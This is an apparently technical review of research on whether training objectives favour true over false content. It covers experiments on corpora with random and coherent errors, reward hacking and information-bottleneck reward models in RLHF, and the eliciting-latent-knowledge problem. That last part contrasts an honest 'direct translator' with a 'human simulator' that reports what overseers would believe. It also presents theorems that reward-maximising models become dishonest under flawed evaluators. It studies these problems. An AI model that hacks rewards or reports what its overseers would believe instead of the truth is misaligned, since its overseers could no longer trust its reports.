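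### What the loss rewards when answers conflict

Suppose a corpus answers each problem correctly half the time and otherwise gives one of N equally common wrong answers. If a model gives the correct answer probability s and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones, its average loss per answer, in bits, is

½ log₂(1/s) + ½ log₂(1/(1 − s)) + ½ log₂ N.

The last term is the extra loss when errors take many forms. It is zero for one wrong answer and 1.79 bits for twelve. But it doesn't depend on s, so the loss is lowest at s = ½ for every N. A model that predicts this text as well as possible gives half its probability to falsehoods, whether they are scattered or follow a rule.

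The two cases differ in how the false half is divided. With twelve wrong answers, each gets about 4%, so the correct answer is by far the most likely and an observer can identify it. With a single false rule, the two answers are equally likely and T has to encode both. Nothing in the text marks the correct one, though an observer who already knows the false rule can identify it.

A preference above one half must therefore come from something other than the average loss, such as an implicit penalty on the model's length or incomplete training. Krestnikov started from the length penalty and predicted that training filters out scattered falsehoods but keeps those that follow a rule, because random mistakes take far longer to describe than a consistent false rule.

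### The corpora and the measure

Krestnikov's main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the wrong solution might have an error in the last step and give 2x + 11. In the coherent corpus, the wrong solutions use the same false rule for every problem of a given type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer to this problem is 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on each corpus, with four runs per condition.

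The usual test, pairwise accuracy, measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. If a problem has five possible errors and a model gives the correct answer 50% of the time and each error 10%, its pairwise accuracy is 100%, although it answers wrongly half the time. Spreading the wrong answers over more kinds of error can raise the score without making the model correct more often. The comparison is fair if each fact has only one false version, as in *Layer of Truth* (2025), which trains models on true statements mixed with a single counterfactual for each.

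Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and computes

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(error)],

where the sum runs over the whole list. In the example with five errors, the share is 50%. It is also 50% for a model that remembers exactly which error the corpus contained and splits its probability between that error and the correct solution. The neutral value is thus the same however many forms the errors take.

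### A modest preference at one size

The results on the main corpora, in per cent, were:

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | False rule: share | False rule: share, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

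With random errors, the largest models' share of correct solutions was 9 percentage points above the neutral share. Their pairwise accuracy was 37 points above its own chance level. Pairwise accuracy also suggested a strong preference for correct solutions at model sizes where the share of correct solutions showed none.

The very low shares in small models don't show a preference for errors, because a small model spreads probability over solutions that weren't in its training data, and a sum over a dozen errors collects all of it. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without errors, where the share should be 100%, it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The same effect could hide a small preference for the truth. On a second corpus, in which the correct and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, the preference appeared in models with at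 least 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The models did not favor the true rule over the coherent false one. The false rule's solutions were on average 0.58 characters shorter, and Krestnikov attributes the shares below 50% to this difference, since shorter strings tend to get more probability. Comparing only solutions of equal length removes about half of the shortfall at each model size. The rest may arise because the smaller models had not learned some of the arithmetic, since a model that can't work out the correct answer can't give it much probability.

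A rule's frequency mattered much more than its correctness. The smallest models ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

By the formula above, a share of 59% adds only 0.024 bits per answer compared with the optimal even split, so the loss only weakly penalizes it. Krestnikov's figures imply that the 86-million-parameter models gave roughly 59% of the probability to the correct solution, 17% to the error the corpus contained, and 24% to errors it never contained for that problem. These models had evidently not finished learning the errors, which fits incomplete training as an explanation at least as well as description length.

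The models' own answers show a larger difference. Choosing the most probable token at each step, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. Some gap would appear even if the share showed no preference, because the correct answer only has to be more probable than each individual error.

### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

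The first version of the paper argued that models prefer the truth more strongly as the false system takes longer to describe. Its main evidence came from corpora with several false rules, in which each problem followed a rule chosen at random. Pairwise accuracy jumped from 47% with one rule to 79% with two, and reached 90% with ten. Krestnikov had attributed the jump to the extra description length needed to record which rule applied to which problem.

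The share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so adding rules did not raise it. The extra rules only divided the probability of false answers among more answers. The loss formula gives the same result, since the extra rules add the same amount to the loss, ½ log₂ N, for every s.

A second experiment used one deterministic false rule and varied its length. The rule added a number to the first product in each calculation, taking that number from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If description length determined the preference, the correct answer's share should rise as the table grows. At 86 million parameters, that share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against only the one error in the corpus, but it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% when measured against all the errors the table could produce. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its guesses over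 the entries, so comparing the correct answer with only one error inflates the correct answer's share.

Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every scale and that coherent errors do better than chance because they are simpler. Compression remains a possible explanation for the difference between random and coherent errors, but these experiments do not measure whether it is the cause.

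The table with a single entry is an exception to the main result. Although it is one coherent false rule that adds the same number every time, models of every size gave more probability to the correct answer. The correct answer's share fell from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million, with answer lengths matched. Consistency therefore doesn't always make a false rule as probable as the truth. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

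### When the model can learn which error will appear

The next experiment kept the list of possible errors fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed how the corpus chose among them. In one corpus the choice was random. In others it depended on the last digit of one, two or three of the numbers in the problem. The more digits were involved, the harder the pattern was to learn. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The ranges below cover all the sizes tested for each corpus, in per cent:

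| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8 |
| By a sum of all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1 |
| By three digits | 47.6–48.8 |
| By two digits | 48.6–49.2 |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7 |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7 |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0 |

The models favored the truth only when they could not predict which error would appear. This agrees with the earlier distinction between random errors and errors that can be predicted from the input, although the measure here is probability rather than what T retains.

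The correct answer still beat the selected error, with 64 to 72% of the probability when only those two were compared, so the 43 to 45% doesn't show a preference for predictable falsehood. For the 474-million-parameter models, that implies roughly 43% for the correct answer, 23% for the selected error and a third for errors that the corpus would never have chosen for that problem. The models had learned the pattern only in part, and the low share may come from less confidence in the correct answer. Krestnikov's saved data can't separate these explanations. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems, so one may have taught the arithmetic better than the other.

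In this experiment, errors that the model can predict from the problem also take fewer bits to store, so even a clear result would not separate the effect of compression from the effect of predictability.

All of this evidence comes from one family of formal mathematics problems and from models far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. The larger models saw less than half of their training text. An older transformer design with 413 million parameters had a share of only 51.2% with random errors, so the advantage may depend partly on the architecture.

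### Swapping names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov tested ordinary prose by replacing the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Random substitution replaced each name with another of the same type. Coherent substitution used one mapping throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov then trained models with up to 86 million parameters on equal amounts of original and altered text.

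The models assigned higher probability to the original paragraph than to its coherently altered version in 45.9 to 48.7% of cases. Each paragraph has one altered version, so 50% would indicate no preference, and the models did not filter out the consistent substitution. However, the altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer, and too few pairs had equal lengths to control for this.

The corresponding figure for random substitution, 69.5 to 71.5%, is not evidence that the model favors truth. A typical paragraph has eight names, each with many possible replacements, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would choose correctly in almost every comparison. Krestnikov tried to compute the correct name's share of the total for paragraphs with a single name, but there were about 2,800 possible replacements, and even a model trained only on unaltered text gave the correct name 5.6%.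 The Wikipedia test therefore supports only the half of the prediction that concerns coherent falsehood.

### Averaging out independent mistakes

Other experiments also find that a model can assign the true answer the highest probability without favoring it beyond its frequency in the training text. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts, each with a different mix of true and false beliefs about a fictional world. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers from its probabilities instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model had reproduced the frequencies in the text, and the improvement came from choosing the most frequent answer. Zhang, Zhu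 and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, had used the same effect to produce a chess model that could outperform every player in its training data.

This fails when people share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still answer correctly if those who know a subject write about it more often. Suppose 90 of 100 people hold the same false belief and write one text each, while the other 10 know the truth and write 20 each. The truth then appears in 200 of 290 texts, and the model's most probable answer is correct. But the model is correct here because the truth appears more often in the text, so the result would reverse if the 90 wrote three texts each.

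*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes transformers that learned to add numbers of increasing length, partly from their own answers. They performed well even when up to 80% of the training data had random labels. Their own mistakes did more harm than random labels with comparable accuracy, presumably because those mistakes followed patterns that further training could reinforce. Noise that doesn't resemble an answer has even less effect. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that 5% random noise raised the next-token loss by only 0.2%.

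### Consistent falsehood in larger models

Evidence from larger models mostly concerns fine-tuning on one-sided text, not an equal mixture like Krestnikov's. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that all agreed on a false claim. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. For most claims, it kept asserting the false claim when told that its training had included something false, and when another model argued against it.

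Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on false documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A probe could also distinguish such claims from genuine knowledge. The false documents agreed with one another, but the law of gravity has consequences throughout the model's earlier training text. A falsehood may therefore have to be consistent with a great deal of other text to go undetected, which Krestnikov's small corpora could hardly test. Consistent with this, one of Krestnikov's side experiments found that adding cross-checks between different kinds of problem to the coherent corpus raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 71% in the smallest models, although Krestnikov did not measure the share.

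Models trained on two contradictory versions of a fact seem to keep both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on invented biographies in which 1,000 people had two contradictory entries, for example with different universities. They compared these models with others trained on only one entry per person. In GPT-2 XL, both models were equally confident through the middle layers, but in the last eight of 48 layers, the model trained on contradictory entries became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. Replacing the output of one late attention layer could switch the answer in 21 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and method, so the alternative was still available.

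A model's answer to a direct question can also be a poor guide to what it has retained. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents, then on true ones to correct them. The correction restored the models' answers about the fact but not the decisions that depended on it.

### A variable for truth, or for the source

Distinguishing true text from false text can lower a language model's loss because it helps predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In the paper's artificial data, each sequence contains two claims. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects an error in the first claim can lower its confidence in the usual completion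 of the second. With many possible completions, this lowers the loss per sequence by the binary entropy h(ρ), which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Small transformers trained with ρ = 0.99 memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches. Their activations began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the models became less confident after a false claim. Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, also gave the correct answer a lower probability after false claims, about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting its activations in the direction from false statements towards true ones tended to raise that probability again.

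The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues use news articles in which annotators marked each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have. Two events from the same article were both marked false in 0.09% of cases, twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record how the article presents each event. If an article says "nobody was hurt", the injury is marked false, although the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, but they don't establish that factual errors do.

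Ravfogel and colleagues also define the true answer as the frequent one and make the false answers random, so the true sequences are the predictable ones. Suppose the false sequences followed a coherent mapping, like the one that turned France into Japan. A model that recognises from the first claim which system a text follows could then predict the second claim exactly. This again saves h(ρ) bits, so the loss rewards the variable equally, but the variable now records which of two sources the text came from. If the sources are equally common and equally easy to learn, swapping the true and false sources would not change the loss.

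## When the supervision signal is human judgement

After learning from text, most chat models are then trained on people's judgements of their answers. The supervision signal Y is now a choice between two answers, or a grade. Errors in these judgements are often systematic, because an answer that misleads one rater is likely to mislead others. Researchers have proposed compression both to keep irrelevant features out of a model of people's preferences and to get honest answers to questions that people can't check.

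### A bottleneck on preference labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers a is

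1 / (1 + exp[r(b) − r(a)]).

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95% of the time.

The scores are only estimates, so a language model can learn to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, attribute much of it to reward models that rely on features unrelated to what people prefer, such as length. Their remedy is to train the reward model with a variational bottleneck, which maximises

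I(T;Y) − b I(X;T|Y).

X is the pair of answers, Y is the rater's choice, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Because T depends on Y only through X, I(X;T|Y) equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). The objective is therefore the ordinary bottleneck with β = 1 + 1/b. Training uses the variational upper bound on I(X;T) in place of I(X;T|Y), so the effective β is 1/b.

The encoder is a language model with an extra output layer, and a small network turns a noisy sample of T into a score. Each answer has its own T and its own penalty. If the two answers in a pair are independent samples, an optimal T doesn't need to distinguish answers that raters would choose equally often against every alternative. A false answer that raters find as convincing as a true one then gets the same T and the same score.

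### Length as a cue

Whether the bottleneck removes length depends on how raters choose. Suppose one answer in each pair is more accurate and one is longer, and in 80% of pairs the accurate answer is also the longer one. T can record which answer is accurate, which is longer, or both. Recording either fact takes 1 bit, and recording both takes 1.722 bits. The table gives the bits each option provides about the rater's choice:

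| How raters choose | Accuracy | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accurate answer, 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0.278 |
| The accurate answer, 90% of the time if it is longer and 60% if it is shorter | 0.366 | 0.278 | 0.431 |
| The longer answer, 90% of the time if it is accurate and 60% if it isn't | 0.278 | 0.366 | 0.431 |

In the first row, raters ignore length. It predicts their choices only because it tends to accompany accuracy, and the bottleneck drops it.

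In the other two rows, raters respond to both length and accuracy, so a T that keeps everything relevant to their choices has to record both. This is worthwhile only when β is above about 11. At lower values, T keeps only the feature that better predicts the choices, which is accuracy in the second row and length in the third. A strong compression penalty (low β) can therefore remove a length cue that raters follow, but only if they follow accuracy more closely. The raters pick the accurate answer 84% of the time in the second row and 80% in the third, so their overall accuracy is a poor guide to which feature T keeps.

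Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* and found that, during training, language models using the bottlenecked reward model wrote substantially shorter answers than those using an ordinary one. The researchers argue that detail can be relevant to preferences but that "sheer length is not". That may be a good account of what raters should value, but the objective depends only on what they chose. The shorter answers fit either of the first two rows, and they don't show whether the penalty also removed something useful.

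### The win rates and the judge

In the 2024 experiments, Miao and colleagues first used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on its choices, and in some runs they reversed a random 25% of the labels. When a language model was trained against an ordinary small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large one eventually fell. When the small reward model had an information bottleneck, both scores kept rising, with or without the reversed labels.

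This is good evidence that the bottleneck helps with random errors, as the theory suggests. It can't show anything about systematic errors, because the experiment defines the large reward model's preferences as correct.

For real preference data, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the answers of the finished language models. On questions asking for help, it preferred the model trained with the bottleneck in 54.5% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. The 2025 paper repeated the comparison with four language models. It also included a common alternative, which penalises the language model for moving its token probabilities away from their values before this training. These are the percentages of wins and losses for the bottleneck:

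| Language model | Ordinary reward model, helpfulness | Ordinary reward model, harmlessness | With probability penalty, helpfulness | With probability penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5–13.9 | 63.6–7.6 | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5–8.6 | 68.6–9.5 | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1–13.4 | 69.7–5.9 | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5–20.1 | 69.2–6.5 | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 |

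The bottleneck clearly beat the ordinary reward model. But for two of the four language models, it lost to the probability penalty slightly more often than it won on harmlessness questions. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these questions.

GPT-4 is itself a judge of preference. The 2025 paper cites earlier findings that GPT-4's judgements agree well with people's, and the authors reversed the order of the answers to cancel any bias towards the first. In 2024 they also noted that the win rates depend on the wording of GPT-4's instructions. More fundamentally, a judge that agrees with people may share their mistakes. If a language model learned to exploit a misconception common to the raters and GPT-4, its win rate would rise.

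One of the 2025 tests, TruthfulQA, has an answer key that doesn't depend on preferences. It asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the reward model has to score the true answer above the false ones. The bottleneck raised accuracy from 40.6% to 46.9% with Llama2-7B, but by only 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points with the other three models. Accuracy at predicting preferences from the same source as the training data changed by less than half a point in seven of eight comparisons. The TruthfulQA result is the most direct evidence in either paper that compression helps with truth, but the effect is small for most of the models.

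### Outliers in the compressed space

Both papers report that reward-hacked answers tend to have unusual values of T. The 2025 version measures this with the Mahalanobis distance,

√[(t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ)],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of T for answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Dividing by the covariance makes a departure count for more in a direction where T normally varies little. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a coordinate whose standard deviation is 0.1, but as only 0.5 in one whose standard deviation is 1.

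Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were much further from the mean than normal answers. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking. Miao and colleagues therefore reduce each answer's reward during training by a multiple of its distance from the mean. On harmlessness, this version won 35 to 44% of comparisons against the bottleneck alone and lost 16 to 20%.

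GPT-4 identified the hacked answers using a list of faults that included excessive caution, missing the point of the question, and repetitive text. Readers can see these faults, so the faults should affect preferences and therefore T. But a convincing falsehood gets the same optimal T, and so the same distance, as a true answer that raters like equally well. The distance could also penalise a correct answer unlike any the language model had given before.

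### Rewards for correct outcomes

A grader who checks only the final answer may also reward a shortcut that reaches the right answer without valid reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that a compressed T can leave out the reasoning if the shortcut predicts the reward just as well without it.

They also derive a limit on what more data can achieve. Let η be the share of new problems on which the shortcut still works, and δ a lower bound on the average error on the rest. The overall error is then at least

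(1 − η) δ.

If the shortcut works on 70% of new problems and the error on the rest is at least 50%, the overall error is at least 15%, regardless of the number of training examples. Marty and colleagues' learners reach a crossover at which they abandon a simple shortcut, but there is no such crossover here because the shortcut does not increase training error.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues used 472 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They changed a rule in each problem, for instance by stating that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They compared models trained with rewards for final answers against models trained with rewards for each step. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

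| Model | Reward | Ordinary rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Chen and colleagues also looked for the changed rules inside the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, using problems in which a symbol such as "+" stood for a different operation. The accuracy of a probe for the actual operation stayed near chance in every layer of the models rewarded for final answers, but rose in the later layers of the models rewarded for each step. These probing results come from one run per model.

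The large differences suggest that rewarding steps changes what a model represents as well as what it answers. They don't show that compression caused the failures, because the experiment didn't vary a compression penalty. The "shortcut" was ordinary arithmetic, which gives the right answer to ordinary problems. Rewarding the model for following the stated rule at each step provides a more informative Y, which could explain the improvement without any pressure to compress.

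Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may become better at memorising shortcuts, since the gap in accuracy between ordinary problems and those with changed rules grew from 29.9 points in the smaller Qwen model to 35.6 in the larger one. But the larger model was better at both kinds of problem, and the proportional drop was almost the same. Accuracy under the changed rules was 56% of ordinary accuracy in the smaller model and 55% in the larger.

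Rewarding steps requires a person or another model to judge them. Chen and colleagues argue that an imperfect judge can still help, provided its shortcuts fail in different cases from those of the model being trained. The same condition applied to the two cameras, which did not help against a screen that fooled both.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The other use of compression concerns a model that already represents the truth. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a complicated series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor may have to represent the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. They want to train a second model, called the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

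People can give reliable answers only for cases they understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly. One, the direct translator, finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Their answers differ when the diamond is gone but the video looks normal.

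If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside and ask what happens when every training answer is right. Both reporters then fit the data equally well, so a penalty on the model could determine which one training produces.

### Penalties on complexity and computation

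A penalty on complexity seems at first to favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a complete model of how people understand the world and draw conclusions, while the translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's state.

But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's length can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents people and furniture, the translator is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translator needs more and more steps to get from those quantities to people. They consider this example unrealistic, but think other mismatches between human concepts and a model's could have the same effect.

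Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, while the translator takes 4 million for a small predictor and 16 million for a large one. A penalty on description length then favours the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one. Adding correctly answered questions to the training data would not change this, because both reporters have the same loss on each of them. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question would shorten the translator, but Christiano and colleagues point out that even a single concept could become arbitrarily hard to translate.

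A penalty on computation is more promising. The human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion each time, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage might persist as predictors grow. But a translator for a predictor with 10 trillion variables may have to examine many of them to answer one question. If the human reasoning is easy enough to carry out in full, the simulator's computation stays constant as predictors grow, and the translator eventually needs more computation than the simulator.

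Some real-world problems are too hard to solve in full, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. The training questions would have to include problems that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, and an encrypted message might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a suitable set of questions exists, but say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the one for complexity.

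They also consider penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the finished video, whereas the predictor may work out earlier that the diamond is gone. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, the reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. The reporter can save computation by answering "safe" at that point.

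Checking for consistency across many inputs might make the simulator's task harder, since it would also have to keep its false accounts compatible with one another. Honest answers could then require the least computation. However, the effort needed to pass these checks may depend mainly on what people can detect, so it might not grow with the predictor either. Christiano and colleagues describe this objection as far from watertight.

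### Compressing the state before the reporter sees it

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 entries and 32 prizes. One prize-winning idea, submitted by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and also by an entrant identified as "P", was to compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter.

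A separate model, the compressor, turns the state into a smaller representation T that can still be used to answer a large set of questions. Training either minimises the size of T or penalises T when another model can reconstruct the video from it. The human simulator needs the details of the video to predict what a person would believe. If T keeps the facts but not those details, answering honestly should be easier for the reporter.

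The counterexample puts the human simulator inside the compressor. The compressor computes which answers a person would consider likely after seeing the video, then encodes those answers as briefly as possible. The code contains no information about the video beyond the answers, so it passes the test meant to exclude simulation. It also discards everything in the predictor's state that the person could not understand, so it can be shorter than a code that preserves those facts, and the reporter cannot recover them.

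This can happen even with perfect training answers. In the vault example, suppose people label only the cases they understand, the real diamond and the visible theft, but the size penalty applies to all three cases. The compressor must then place the unlabelled screen in one of the two groups. Grouping it with the real diamond takes 0.811 bits and with the visible theft 1 bit, so the penalty favours the mistaken belief.

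This preference can reverse if the situations have different frequencies. If the diamond is safe in 20% of cases, visibly stolen in 60%, and stolen with the theft hidden by a screen in 20%, the true grouping takes 0.722 bits and the human one takes 0.971. The penalty now favours the true grouping, but only because thefts are common enough to give it the lower entropy. The labels contain no evidence about the screen in either version.

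The Alignment Research Center has reservations about its own counterexample. It is unclear whether anyone could compute the ideal code, since the simplest method would have to list every possible world. The compression step seems to make dishonest reporting harder, and direct translation might be the best code that a real compressor can find. The counterexample defeats the proposal only if we also assume that some approximation to the human-based code takes little compute. The Center expects the best practical compressor to use something like translation in some places and something like human simulation in others.

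Other entrants proposed penalising a reporter for each part of the predictor's state it uses. This fails if predicting a person's belief takes fewer parts than establishing the truth. Rewarding reporters for answers that vary more with the predictor's state can also fail, because a reporter can use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories consistent with the video. Its answers then carry plenty of information about the state but are no more likely to be true.

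### When honest answers earn the most reward

Friedl and colleagues prove general results about training a model to report its beliefs. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers it the most likely answer. An answer can therefore be honest but wrong, as when a football referee trusts a reliable linesman who makes a mistake.

Correct feedback rewards honesty. If a referee earns a bonus for each correct decision and an infallible video review checks every one, the best policy is always to give the most likely answer. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same if the model's information settles the question and the model is capable enough. Random errors in the feedback need not change the incentive. If an evaluator reverses 20% of grades at random, a true answer still earns the reward 80% of the time, compared with 20%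 for a false one.

Their first negative theorem covers an evaluator who makes "learnable mistakes" during training, meaning that for some question and some information available to the model, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. Every model that earns the highest possible reward is then dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer.

An evaluator who is wrong about 30% of blurred pictures doesn't meet this definition if the model can't tell which ones, because the evaluator's most likely answer is still the truth. But one who misses the thief's screen nine times in ten does meet it. The labels still contain enough evidence for a sufficient T to separate the screen from the real diamond, so the representation can be truthful even though the answer that earns the most reward, "safe", is false.

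The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. During training, a model that gives the true answer and one that gives the evaluator's answer behave identically, so they earn the same reward. If the training method selects models only by reward, it may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. It assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating unfamiliar concepts.

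This theorem can still apply to a compression penalty, even though the penalty can distinguish between models that behave identically, because Friedl and colleagues define indifference in terms of what the developers know. If the developers can't tell which model the penalty favours, the method is still indifferent. To avoid the theorem, they would need evidence that the honest reporter is the shorter or faster model for their particular predictor, and the Center's counterexamples describe predictors for which it isn't.

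The theorem about learnable mistakes applies only to models that earn the highest possible reward, and a strong penalty on length can favour a shorter model that earns slightly less. If people answer 1% of the training questions wrongly in a way that only the simulator can predict, the 4-million-bit translator needs 0.081 more bits per answer than the 10-million-bit simulator. The translator therefore has the shorter total description up to about 74 million answers, after which the objective favours the simulator.
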